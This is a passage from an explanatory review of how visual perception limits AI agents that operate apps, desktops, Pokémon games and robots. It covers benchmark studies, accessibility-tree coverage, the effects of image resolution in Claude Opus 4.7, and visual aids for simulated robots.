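The study shows that a model can score well on fixed screenshots and still have fragile perception. However, all three models have only 7 billion parameters and share the same base model, and the study did not include the leading commercial agents, so it does not show that the strongest agents have the same problem.

### The same errand in a different app

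In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (September 2026), Tran, Koh and colleagues made a larger change by writing 100 phone tasks, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m., and having agents do each one in several apps with the same function. Eleven of the apps came from AndroidWorld, which many developers use to test and tune their agents, and 41 were new. A person confirmed that every task could be done in every app with the taps, swipes and typing available to the agents.

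Eleven agents averaged 38.7% in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Scores fell more for stronger models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro dropping from 81.1% to 52.1% on tasks taken from AndroidWorld.

The 11.4-point average drop can't be attributed entirely to weak visual perception. The new apps differ in workflow as well as appearance, some may be harder to use, and the agents may have been trained on the original apps. The agents received an accessibility tree with every screenshot, so they did not rely on pixels alone.

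In a further comparison, another model wrote a short list of sub-goals from the instruction without seeing the app. For five of the agents, this list raised success by 3.2 points in half of the task categories and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other half, so the agents did not fail mainly because they didn't know the general outline of the task.

The researchers also tested the effect of better aim by pairing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 with a separate model trained to locate controls. In the new apps, Gemini's success rate rose 8.9 points on the AndroidWorld tasks but fell 4.2 points on the newly written ones. GPT-5.1's rose 8.8 and 0.8 points, respectively. The average gain was less than 4 points, so better aim might recover some of the loss, but these agents still did much worse in the new apps than in the original ones.

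Two AI judges also labeled the failures. Gemini attributed most of them to planning, while a Qwen model given the same runs attributed them mainly to grounding and execution. Gemini's labels matched human labels more often than Qwen's did, but still only 45% of the time.

### Controls without names

Even when software has an accessibility tree, an agent may still need sight, because developers have to write much of the tree's text themselves. A button marked "Save" already has words on it, but a button that shows only a picture of a bin needs a written description. Without one, the tree may record little more than an unnamed button at certain coordinates.

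*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how often these descriptions exist in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. In Rico, collected in 2017, 17.74% of the elements that needed a description had one. In AndroidControl, collected in 2024, 57.27% did. The collections cover different apps, which were recorded differently, so the figures don't show how much developers have improved.

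Input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, were the least likely to have descriptions, with 2.20% having them in Rico and 27.21% in AndroidControl. An agent needs these controls to fill in a form. Counting the grey hint text inside empty fields as a description raises the AndroidControl figure only to 30.99%.

All of these percentages are probably too low, because the tree doesn't distinguish decorative pictures, which need no description, from meaningful ones, and a nearby label sometimes supplies the missing name. Tappable icons and buttons without text do need a description. In the older collection 33.20% of them had one, and in the newer collection 62.75% did, which still leaves more than a third without one.

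Existing tests may also overstate how well agents that rely on text perform. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 70% of the icons people tapped while demonstrating tasks in AndroidControl had descriptions, about nine percentage points more than the other icons on the same screens. An agent working on unfamiliar tasks might need icons without descriptions more often.

A good text interface lets people who can't rely on the screen complete most computer tasks. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), a study of how people and agents use computers, blind and low-vision participants completed 85% of tasks, taking 211 seconds on average, while sighted participants completed 99%, taking 92 seconds. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially worse with a screen reader or magnifier than in its usual setup. Using a text interface takes skill, and an agent trained mostly on screenshots may lack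 it.

Accessibility trees are sometimes incomplete or missing, so *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main tests. *Tactile* (2026), a system for controlling desktop software, still reads the accessibility text first, then any words it can recognise in the image. It uses visual control only for parts of the screen that neither source identifies.

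### How much of the gap is sight?

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) matches the two interfaces most closely. It uses four programs built for visual tasks, such as finding a room in a 3D building or marking a drawer handle in a scan. Google's Gemini Flash models operated each program either through its screen or through text commands, with the same inputs and operations. The two versions scored within 4 points of each other on every task, and the screen version scored higher on two of the four.

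These tasks depend on images however the agent issues its commands. The comparison therefore measures how much finding and clicking buttons hinders the agent, but provides little evidence about how much misreading a scene does. A later section covers robot experiments that replace the images with descriptions.

| Comparison | Difference | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, original commands | Commands 10.9 points behind | Missing commands |
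| Zhou and colleagues, repaired commands | Commands 10.2 points ahead | Newer model; repairs based on the checking scripts |
| Gu and colleagues, standard phone tasks | Commands 2.5 and 8.7 points ahead | Much stronger models using commands |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Commands between 1.4 points behind and 4.0 ahead | Images needed either way |
| Wang and colleagues, named targets | 3.3 to 6.2 points lost at 70% zoom | Little else, but small models and single clicks only |
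| Tran and colleagues | 11.4 points lost in new apps | Different workflows; familiarity with the original apps |

In the desktop and phone comparisons, the coding agents and screen agents ran in different software, which could also explain some of the difference in their results. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared two ways of giving agents text-based tools and found that the surrounding software made more difference than the type of tool. Agents used only their assigned tools in just 6 of 21 runs, and instructions in the prompt didn't fix this. Zhou and colleagues relied on prompts to keep their agents to one interface, so some of their runs may have used the other one too.

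Strong models seem to gain between zero and about ten points when they work without the screen on tasks that suit both interfaces. Part of any gain comes from quicker actions and newer models. Poor vision could cause more failures than this net figure suggests, because an agent that switches to commands completes some tasks it used to fail but also starts failing others.

Perception is more likely to limit weaker models. In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a model small enough to run locally did far better with accessibility text than with screenshots, where it often clicked imprecisely. The GPT-4-era agents on OSWorld showed the same pattern.

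## Claude Opus 4.7: sharper vision and what it changed

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models accepted. The release allows a before-and-after comparison, though nobody planned it as a test. The new model clicked small targets far more accurately than Claude Opus 4.6, but its score on desktop tasks rose by only about five points. Anthropic changed more than the model's vision, so even that gain may have other causes.

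### How much detail reaches the model

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) reports that the model can process images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 3.75 megapixels (million pixels) in total, up from 1,568 pixels and about 1.15 megapixels for earlier models. Larger images must be scaled down to fit.

Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives the limit on total image size in visual tokens, which are patches of 28 by 28 pixels. The maximum rose from 1,568 patches to 4,784, or from about 1.23 megapixels to 3.75. The old figure is slightly higher than the one in the system card, and the new figure matches. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that for most screenshots the number of patches matters more than the length of the longer side. A 1920-by-1080 screenshot needs 2,691 patches, so it has to be shrunk to 1456 by 819 for an older model.

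An icon shrinks in proportion to the whole image, so a 16-pixel icon on a 3840-by-2160 screen reached the old model at about 6 pixels (16 × 1456 ÷ 3840).

| Screen | Image size, old limit | 16-pixel icon, old limit | Image size, new limit | 16-pixel icon, new limit |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1920 × 1080 | 1456 × 819 | about 12 pixels | unchanged | 16 pixels |
| 3840 × 2160 | 1456 × 819 | about 6 pixels | 2576 × 1449 | about 11 pixels |

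The old model receives a 16-pixel-wide square icon at a width of about 6 pixels, which leaves about 37 pixels in all, compared with 256 in the original, so a small symbol can easily become a smudge. The new model receives it at about 11 pixels wide, or about 115 pixels in all. But many people with large screens set them to enlarge everything. If the system doubles the icon's width to 32 pixels, even the old model receives it at about 12, the same as on the smaller screen. The upgrade therefore helps most with very small controls on very large screens.

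With the extra detail, a 1920-by-1080 screenshot now uses 2,691 visual tokens instead of 1,560, and a 3840-by-2160 one uses about three times as many as before. Agents take a new screenshot on almost every turn, so Anthropic advises developers who don't need the detail to shrink images themselves.

### XBOW's login buttons

The most dramatic result came from XBOW, a security firm whose AI agents search websites for vulnerabilities. *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the firm's "visual acuity" benchmark of 200 cases from real login pages. Each page has several small buttons. It should be obvious which one to click, but the model has to give coordinates precise enough to hit it. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 54.5% of the cases and Opus 4.7 in 98.5%.

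The benchmark mainly measures how well a model locates things. It requires little planning, and a model could get a perfect score without being able to complete a login, which also involves typing the right details and noticing whether they worked.

XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, said in Anthropic's release announcement that the firm's biggest problem with Opus models had "effectively disappeared", and that XBOW could now use Opus for a class of work it had previously ruled out. In Ziegler's more modest account, Opus 4.6 could still log in to websites, because it could retry or control the browser another way, but it was slow enough that XBOW didn't use it for logins. Opus 4.7 was better at logins even with unchanged prompts, though Ziegler doesn't say by how much.

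Retries help explain how a model that misses nearly half its clicks can still get through a login page. If each attempt has a 54.5% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 91% of the time. This only works if the agent notices each miss and stray clicks do no harm.

XBOW's main job is finding vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer than earlier models when each model could take a fixed number of turns, but it did better than them when Ziegler compared the models by the amount of text they processed. Ziegler attributes both results to its tendency to take smaller, more deliberate steps, which has no obvious connection to vision.

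The higher image limit may not explain all of the improvement in acuity either. Ziegler notes that recent Opus models had been getting worse on the benchmark despite having the same image limit. Something else must have made Opus 4.6 less accurate than its predecessors, and Anthropic may have fixed that too. Ziegler also doesn't give the size of XBOW's screenshots, which matters because a browser window of 1280 by 720 pixels, for example, would have reached both models without shrinking.

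A mistake in the harness can also produce this kind of improvement. Anthropic warns developers against assuming that a 1920-by-1080 screenshot shrinks to 1568 by 882, as it would if only the longer side mattered. A harness that assumed this would convert the old model's coordinates wrongly and click 1,300 pixels from the left edge when the button was at 1,400. Opus 4.7 receives the screenshot without shrinking, which removes the error, so a before-and-after comparison would show more accurate clicks even if the model locates buttons no better than before. There is no evidence that XBOW made this mistake.

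### One model at two resolutions

Anthropic ran a cleaner test by running Opus 4.7 twice on each of two benchmarks, once with images shrunk to the old limit and once with images at the new one. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks in which a model must locate a described control in a screenshot of professional software, such as a design program. The average control takes up less than 0.1% of the screen, and most of the screenshots exceed the old limit. FigQA consists of questions about figures in biology papers, so it depends more on reading and reasoning. Anthropic tested the model on each benchmark with and without Python, which models can use to process images.

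| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, old image limit | Opus 4.7, new image limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ScreenSpot-Pro, no tools | 57.7% | 69.0% | 79.5% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, with Python | 83.1% | 85.9% | 87.6% |
| FigQA, no tools | 58.5% | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| FigQA, with Python | 75.1% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Without tools, Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 21.8 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. Higher resolution accounts for slightly less than half of that gain (10.5 points). Opus 4.7 gained the other 11.3 points even at the old resolution limit, so it was much better at locating controls in images of the same resolution. On FigQA, resolution accounts for less than a quarter of the improvement.

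With Python, higher resolution added only 1.7 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.6 on FigQA, where the gain equals about one question out of 181. This is probably because Python lets the model crop and enlarge part of an image, which recovers much of the detail lost in shrinking. An agent that can zoom in gets a similar benefit. Low resolution is therefore a much more serious handicap for a model that has to answer from a single view of the image than for one that can zoom in.

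These runs measure how much higher resolution helps Opus 4.7, and the effect might differ for other models. Anthropic presumably trained Opus 4.7 with larger images in mind, so it may handle shrunken images worse than a model trained only on those. If so, the comparison overstates the benefit of higher resolution.

Results for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model with limited availability at the time, also suggest that resolution isn't the only factor and that greater capability can make up for a less detailed image, at least on ScreenSpot-Pro. Mythos Preview had the old resolution limit but matched Opus 4.7's 79.5% on that test without tools. With Python it scored 92.8%, about five points higher than Opus 4.7.

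### A smaller gain on whole tasks

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 scored 78.0% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 72.7% for Opus 4.6. That is about 19 more tasks out of 361, or roughly a fifth fewer failures. On XBOW's benchmark, Opus 4.7 had 97% fewer failures than Opus 4.6.

One reason for the difference is that OSWorld's screens lost little detail even with the old model. Anthropic runs the benchmark at 1920 by 1080, and the old model saw a 16-pixel icon at about 12 pixels. Anthropic's harness also includes a zoom tool. ScreenSpot-Pro, by contrast, consists mainly of images that had to be shrunk to fit the old limit, and XBOW built its benchmark from small buttons.

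A missed click also matters less in a long task than in a single-click test. Anthropic's setup allows 100 steps per OSWorld task, which leaves room for second attempts, and almost half of the tasks need little clicking. More accurate clicking may therefore mostly save time, as it seems to have done for Opus 4.8 on *OSWorld-Pro*.

Opus 4.7 also had limited room to improve on Opus 4.6, which failed 27.3% of the tasks. Epoch AI had found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. If no agent could pass the faulty ones, there were about 17 points left to gain, and Opus 4.7 gained nearly a third of them. Poor planning or checking, the two main causes of failure in the audit by Dong and colleagues, probably caused many of the remaining failures.

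Mythos Preview fits this explanation. It scored 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified, 1.6 points above Opus 4.7 despite having a lower image limit, according to Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, which summarizes Anthropic's figures. A more capable model could make up for any advantage the extra pixels gave Opus 4.7 on these tasks.

### What else changed

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 is also substantially better at following instructions, makes better use of notes it saves in files, and finds ways to check its work before reporting back. It thinks more at higher effort settings, especially in the later turns of a long task. Any of these changes could prevent the dropped requirements and unchecked results that cause many desktop failures.

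On OSWorld, raising the effort setting so that the model thinks more makes about as much difference as changing the model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 scored about 73% at the lowest setting and 78% at the highest, with the same image limit throughout. Opus 4.6 scored about 73% at its highest setting. More thinking doesn't fully explain the new model's lead, since Opus 4.7 was also four or five points ahead when both models used the lowest setting.

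Opus 4.7 also improved on tasks without images. Vellum reports a rise from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. This removed about 35% of the failures, a larger share than on OSWorld, and better vision probably contributed little. A general improvement in reasoning could therefore account for the whole OSWorld gain. But on a test of finding the right passage in very long texts, Opus 4.7 scored 59.2%, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. Because text scores moved in both directions, we can't use them to infer what Opus 4.7 would have scored on OSWorld without its new vision.

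Changes to the test harness don't explain the five-point difference. For the April tests, Anthropic made the harness more stable and adjusted the prompts, for instance to encourage models to send several predictable actions at once. It then re-ran Opus 4.6 with the same changes and got 72.6%, almost exactly the earlier score.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic reports fixing a bug in the harness that affected the zoom tool when models combined it with batches of actions. It also raised the maximum output per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. After re-testing its earlier models, Anthropic concluded that it had been underreporting their OSWorld scores.

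Opus 4.7's original score of 78.0% was therefore too low, and its 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.6 may also be wrong, because the faults may not have affected both models equally. A model that follows instructions more closely might send more batches and hit the zoom bug more often, and a model that thinks longer is more likely to reach the output limit.

Measuring what the extra pixels contributed would require running Opus 4.7 on OSWorld with screenshots at 1456 by 819 and again at 1920 by 1080, using the corrected harness and the same effort setting. Turning zoom off in half of the runs would show how much zoom compensates for lower resolution. Repeating the test on a 3840-by-2160 desktop would show whether the benefit grows when shrinking the screenshots removes more detail. Anthropic's published OSWorld results don't include such a comparison.

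As a rough guess, resolution would account for about 2.5 of the 5.3 points gained on OSWorld if it contributed the same share as it did on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools. The real contribution was probably smaller, because OSWorld's screenshots lost less detail and agents could zoom in and try again.

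## Playing Pokémon from screenshots

Desktop agents can often make up for poor vision by writing a script or zooming in. In a video game, the screen is usually the agent's only source of information, unless the harness supplies another. In 2025 the Pokémon games became the best-known informal test of agents under these conditions. The player walks a character across a map of square tiles, catches and trains creatures, and earns eight badges by beating eight gym leaders.

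The main story of Pokémon FireRed, one version of the game, takes a person about 25 hours, so an agent has to remember what it has done and where things are. Slowness and mistakes do little harm, because battles wait for the player's choice, and a player who loses one loses some money and has to walk back. But walls, ledges, doors and paths appear only as small blocks of coloured pixels, with no text to identify them.

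### What the 2025 harnesses supplied

Early in 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red. David Hershey, the project's creator, wanted to give the model as little help as possible, but it still needed an overlay on the picture to make sense of the game, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. The harness also supplied text from the game's memory and a tool that walked the character to a chosen tile. Even with this help, Claude took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym, as Qingze Hu (2026) notes in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*.

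Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, set up a similar stream for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) explains, the harness took screenshots and retrieved the character's position, the state of its team and map details. Gemini could call on two specially prompted copies of itself, one to find routes and one to solve boulder puzzles. It finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run, with a harness that stayed the same throughout, took 406.5 hours.

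Google acknowledges in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the model struggled to use the raw pixels, so the harness had to translate the screen into text. During one part of the game, the developer removed the pictures, and Gemini played about as well without them. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the run about how well the model sees. Even though sight hardly mattered, Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the record of play grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

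Without such help, models of that period made almost no progress. *VideoGameBench* (2025) tests whether vision-language models can complete popular video games. Working from raw screenshots in real time, the best models completed 0.48% of the benchmark, and none completed more than 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal, by Hu's account. Hu also examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that just one gave the model only screenshots, but it had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Another harness never passed the screenshot to the model.

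### Poor sight, poor memory and fixed beliefs

These harnesses differ so much that we can learn little about the models by comparing the streams. An anonymous programmer ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red with nearly the same harness, and Julian Bradshaw edited the resulting *Research Notes*. The notes are one person's observations and include few counts, but they describe individual failures in enough detail to separate some of the causes.

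The clearest visual failures occurred in the first room. The staircase is in the back right corner, but the models usually headed for the bed or a plant and confidently said it was the stairs. They then wandered for 50 to 70 actions until they reached the staircase more or less by accident. They did this even though the harness coloured impassable tiles red, walkable tiles cyan and other characters maroon. The programmer also blames poor vision for stalling Anthropic's stream, where Claude could not tell a tree it had to cut down from the ordinary trees around it.

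Claude also had trouble with memory. It would see the Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams, and later forget having seen it. A tool for labeling map coordinates fixed this without improving Claude's vision. The models also often failed to write down how they had solved a hard puzzle, because they had little sense of how long it had taken.

Some mistakes lasted because the models relied on their own earlier text instead of the current screenshot. o3 once misjudged the position of the starter Pokémon's balls, putting them two tiles too far left in its description. It then spent hundreds of actions in a narrow part of the laboratory, though the screen showed that the balls weren't there. Better sight might have prevented the original error, but o3 wasted most of those actions because it didn't recheck the position. Claude 3.7 had very poor sight but was better at abandoning false claims.

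Even when the programmer replaced the screenshot with the game's own record of which tiles block movement, the models couldn't produce a usable map of an area. This was an informal test of how the models would do with perfect perception, and it suggests that they were bad at spatial reasoning as well as sight.

By late 2025, better perception had made the models' other weaknesses easier to notice. Claude Opus 4.5 found doors easily and recognised gyms as soon as they appeared. But it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the fourth gym and even trying to cut through its roof, when it needed to cut down a nearby tree. It gave up and went elsewhere, then returned more than 13,000 steps later and found the tree almost at once.

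The tree looked the same on both visits, so a lack of visible detail can't explain the difference, and sharper images would not have helped. The model apparently overlooked the tree while searching for an open path, which could be called a failure of sight or of attention. Similarly, people counting passes in a basketball video often miss a person in a gorilla suit.

Claude finally completed Pokémon Red with Opus 4.7, the model that accepts larger images. The higher image limit can't have contributed, because the Game Boy screen is only 160 by 144 pixels, far below even the old limit. Opus 4.7 may still have made better use of the same pixels, as it did on ScreenSpot-Pro. The harness also had new tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, though the model rarely zoomed in during the hardest parts.

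### Fable 5 with screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, using only raw screenshots. The model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even when their harnesses included helpful tools. Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

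Hu tried to reproduce the result in July with a harness of about 800 lines of code. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the recent history with a summary the model wrote. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of the game because that was the copy available.

Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. By the preset limit of 2,000 turns, it had beaten four more trainers on the next route, and the total cost was $73.50. This single run covered one of eight badges, so it supports only the first part of Anthropic's claim.

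Hu argues that finishing the game at this pace is a question of budget, but the amount needed is very uncertain. In a follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), Hu estimates that the run covered about 10% of the main story, which implies around 20,000 turns and $735 for the whole game. The first article instead compares the run's 19 minutes on the game's clock with a 25-hour playthrough, which implies about 158,000 turns and $5,800. Neither estimate accounts for the later mazes that held up earlier models for days.

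Other models can now reach the first badge too. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) had agents play Pokémon Blue from screenshots as fast as they could. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the badge. Opus 5 needed about 160,000 frames, or 45 minutes of game time, and Grok 4.6 needed about 477,000. The human record is about 40,000 frames, or 11 minutes. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, stalled well before the gym where the badge is won.

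### Notes about things not yet seen

Hu was ready to publish the FireRed run as a straightforward confirmation, then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, Fable 5 had just chosen its first creature. In its notes, it had already predicted which creature the rival would pick and that a battle would follow. It also planned to walk north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop and take it back to Professor Oak. It did not receive the parcel until 141 turns later, at turn 219.

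The name of the parcel could not have come from the screen, so the model must have learned it in training, perhaps from one of the many online guides to the game. Hu had told the model in the prompt to trust only the screenshot and its notes, not remembered knowledge of Pokémon, but it evidently recalled the plot anyway.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce how much a model needs to see. If a model has learned that the next town is to the north, it only has to spot the next gap or door, rather than explore in every direction and keep track of what it finds. Hu concludes that Fable 5 took its overall route from memory and used the screenshots to follow it.

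A model's memory of a game can also mislead it. Fujinuma and colleagues mention a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro confused two versions of Pokémon and expected to need tea where the game required soda. In the second Gemini run, the developer told the model to act like a newcomer to the game. Google thinks this may have reduced the model's false claims.

Prior knowledge of the game can't fully explain Fable 5's success, because the 2025 models had it too. All three models in *Research Notes* could recall that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of the first town, but they still often mistook a laboratory assistant for him and spent hundreds of actions on the mistake. Fable 5 got much further with much less help, so it must have improved in other ways, probably including better sight, better notes and quicker recovery from mistakes.

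### What happens in unfamiliar games

The cleanest way to tell how much Fable 5 relies on memory rather than sight would be to rearrange FireRed's map without changing its graphics or rules. Doors and walls would be as easy to recognise as before, but remembered routes would no longer work. If the model navigated mainly by sight, it would play nearly as well. Hu has proposed this test and, in the meantime, has run the model on three other games.

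One was Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. Fable 5 played for 763 turns, including restarts from the beginning, and never got past Route 29, near the start of the game. It had correctly inferred that the character can jump down ledges but not climb them, and it searched methodically for a gap. Hu attributes the failure to the model's vaguer memory of Crystal's map, since its vision was the same in both games. Even if that is right, the model could not see well enough to find the way without a clear memory of the map. Crystal is an older game with coarser graphics, which may have made the gap harder to see.

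This run also weakens Hu's contrast between Fable 5's progress in FireRed and the *VideoGameBench* scores of less than 1% on Crystal, because Fable 5 did not get far on Crystal either.

Fable 5 did better in Pokémon Sapphire, where it won the first badge at about turn 1,110. Hu found in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model's notes again described events before they happened, including a robbery and a delivery that take place after the badge. The model called the game Ruby throughout its notes and never checked the screen to find out which version it was playing. The mistake did little harm because the two games have nearly the same story. Hu attributes the faster progress mainly to harness changes that gave the model more freedom over its notes and let it press more buttons per turn.

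The most informative comparison used Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, an unofficial game that fans built from FireRed and released in January 2026. Fable 5 is unlikely to have seen a guide to it. *The Brave Wanderer* compares the first 2,000 turns of each game:

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Progress, as human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
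| Text produced, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

The model made about a third as much progress and ran into obstacles more often. The raw count of the word "blocked" exaggerates the difference because the model also wrote far more in the second run; relative to the amount of text, the word was about twice as common. The new game also starts in a warehouse maze that Hu considers much harder than FireRed's opening town, so missing knowledge doesn't account for all of the lost progress.

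At turn 456, Fable 5 stood in front of a red-roofed building, said it looked like a Pokémon Center, and walked on. At turn 1,570, it received a quest involving a chef at the Pokémon Center. It went back to its base instead, and shortly before the run ended, it was still guessing in its notes which stairway might lead to the Center. Hu concludes from the run that the bottleneck is turning pixels into a spatial map, and that memory is not the problem.

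This episode looks more like a memory failure. The model recognised the building on sight, but its notes did not preserve the location, and the harness had discarded the visual history more than 50 times by the time the quest arrived. In *Research Notes*, map labels fixed the same problem in a model with much weaker vision. Hu's explanation fits the frequent collisions better than it fits this episode. A rerun with map labels would show how much of the wandering came from memory failure.

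Fujinuma and colleagues compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a little-known game of the same type, in a test that needs no vision. Ten models tried to shorten a recorded sequence of button presses that reached the first gym. All ten found a faster sequence for Pokémon, though none improved it by more than 1%. Four never produced an edited sequence for Tuxemon that reached the gym. The models' rankings on the two games had a correlation of −0.18, which the researchers take as evidence that success in a famous game does not predict success in an unfamiliar one. The correlation is weak evidence because the Pokémon ranking depends on tiny differences. The four failures on Tuxemon are more persuasive, and they suggest that unfamiliar games are harder for reasons other than vision.

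### Board games: seeing, rules and look-ahead

Board games make it easier to test the stages separately because the position of every piece is known exactly. *Seeing Without Understanding*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used controlled tests to find out why vision-language models fail at games like chess. The models had trouble reading the board, applying the rules and thinking ahead.

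When the models misread a board, they tended to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction. A model might identify a knight and the pawn beside it correctly, and keep the right distance between them, but place both one column too far to the right. Such location errors are hard to catch because the misread position can look plausible. In a game with walls, the same kind of error would put a doorway one tile away from its actual position.

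Even with a perfect reading of the board, the models still misapplied the rules. They were also much better at checking whether a completed move was legal than at predicting whether a future move was possible. Stronger versions of the models and step-by-step instructions did not remove these weaknesses.

*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) had 13 models write programs that play games, and scored how accurately they extracted information from the screen and how well they played. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.34, and the model that ranked last at reading the screen ranked sixth at strategy. The researchers conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive.

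The board-game results help explain why Pokémon suits these models better than chess does. An agent in Pokémon can press a button, look at the next screenshot and see whether the character moved, and a wrong guess about a wall usually wastes one turn. In chess, the agent has to work out the consequences before it moves, and it can't take the move back.

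## Chat models driving robots

A model controlling a robot must work out from camera images what is where and how to reach it, as it must from screenshots when playing Pokémon. But the robot's distances don't come in whole tiles, and objects can keep moving while the model decides what to do. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested twelve general-purpose models from five developers on simulated robots and several models on a real one. It also tested whether poor vision limited the models' performance. The results suggest that these models have more trouble locating things and tracking their own position than identifying what they see, and that other limits would remain even with perfect vision.

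### Bodies and controls

The simplest bodies were toy systems in a physics simulator: a pendulum to balance upright, a hopping robot, and TwinFlipper, a new pinball-like game in which the model tries to keep a ball in the air. The harder ones were a fixed-base robot arm in a simulated kitchen, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 motorised joints, and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29.

The control methods ranged from setting each motor's torque to commanding a policy already trained to move the robot. In between, the model wrote a Python program or trained a new policy for up to four hours. With the robot dog, for instance, the model chose a speed and a rate of turn, and the already trained policy moved the legs. The researchers paused the simulator while a model chose its next torque, but kept the simulator running for the arm, which holds its position between commands.

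Results depended on the controls as much as on the model. Opus 4.6 could keep the robot dog balanced using torques but couldn't make it stand up. Its Python program balanced the dog for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. No model got the collapsed humanoid to stand. However, models could steer the dog through simple navigation tasks when they used a trained walking policy.

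For the arm, direct control meant sending seven numbers that moved the gripper, turned it, and opened or closed it. After each movement, the model received images and force sensor readings, but never object coordinates. Each model made 200 attempts across 40 tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 attempts (5.5%), and many models succeeded in none.

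Newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. Mythos Preview grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks, because it made fewer mistakes and adjustments.

### Which visual aids helped

Berman and colleagues gave the models extra information about the scene to test whether sight was the main limit on performance. For the dog, they measured the effect on a score out of 100 that combined eleven tasks, such as finding a hidden red ball, crossing a maze, and walking back to the start after all the markers had vanished.

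| Aid | Robot | What it provided | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth map | Arm | Distances across the whole image | Little |
| Labelled outlines | Arm | The shape and identity of each object | Little |
| Cursor | Arm | The object and distance at a chosen point | Large gain for every model |
| Depth colours | Dog | Distances, overlaid on the camera view | Little; slightly harmful for stronger models |
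| Crosshair | Dog | The centre of the camera view | Little |
| Third-person camera | Dog | A view from behind and above, replacing the forward view | −3.6 points for Opus 4.6, +5.8 for Opus 4.7, +10.7 for Mythos Preview |
| Compass | Dog | Heading in degrees, as text | Gain in every configuration tested |

The cursor is a small red X that the model can move around the image from the gripper's camera to query what is at that point and how far away it is. With the cursor, Mythos Preview completed 16 of 50 attempts (32%) across ten tasks, compared with 3 of 50 (6%) without it. The problem that the cursor fixed had therefore lowered the model's success rate by 26 percentage points.

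That problem was probably more about locating objects than identifying them. The cursor did both, but the labelled outlines also identified objects and barely helped. The depth map contained distances for every part of the scene, but the model had to work them out visually, while the cursor gave it the distance to the one point it asked about.

The gain may have other explanations. Using the cursor makes the model examine a target before it moves, which may prevent some careless grasps. The cursor settings also turn on the gripper camera, so the closer view could account for part of the gain if the ordinary runs lacked that camera. Mythos Preview still failed two thirds of its attempts with the cursor, so locating targets was not its only problem.

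The compass gave the model its heading, which a single image may not show. A plain wall can look the same whether the camera faces north or east, and even a person with perfect eyesight would have to remember every turn to know the direction. The gain from the compass is therefore better evidence that the model tracks state poorly than that it sees poorly. The third-person camera results fit this explanation, because the camera helped most on tasks where the dog had to keep track of its own position. It generally hurt performance when the model had to judge a turn from the forward view, although Mythos Preview improved even there.

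### Replacing the images with words

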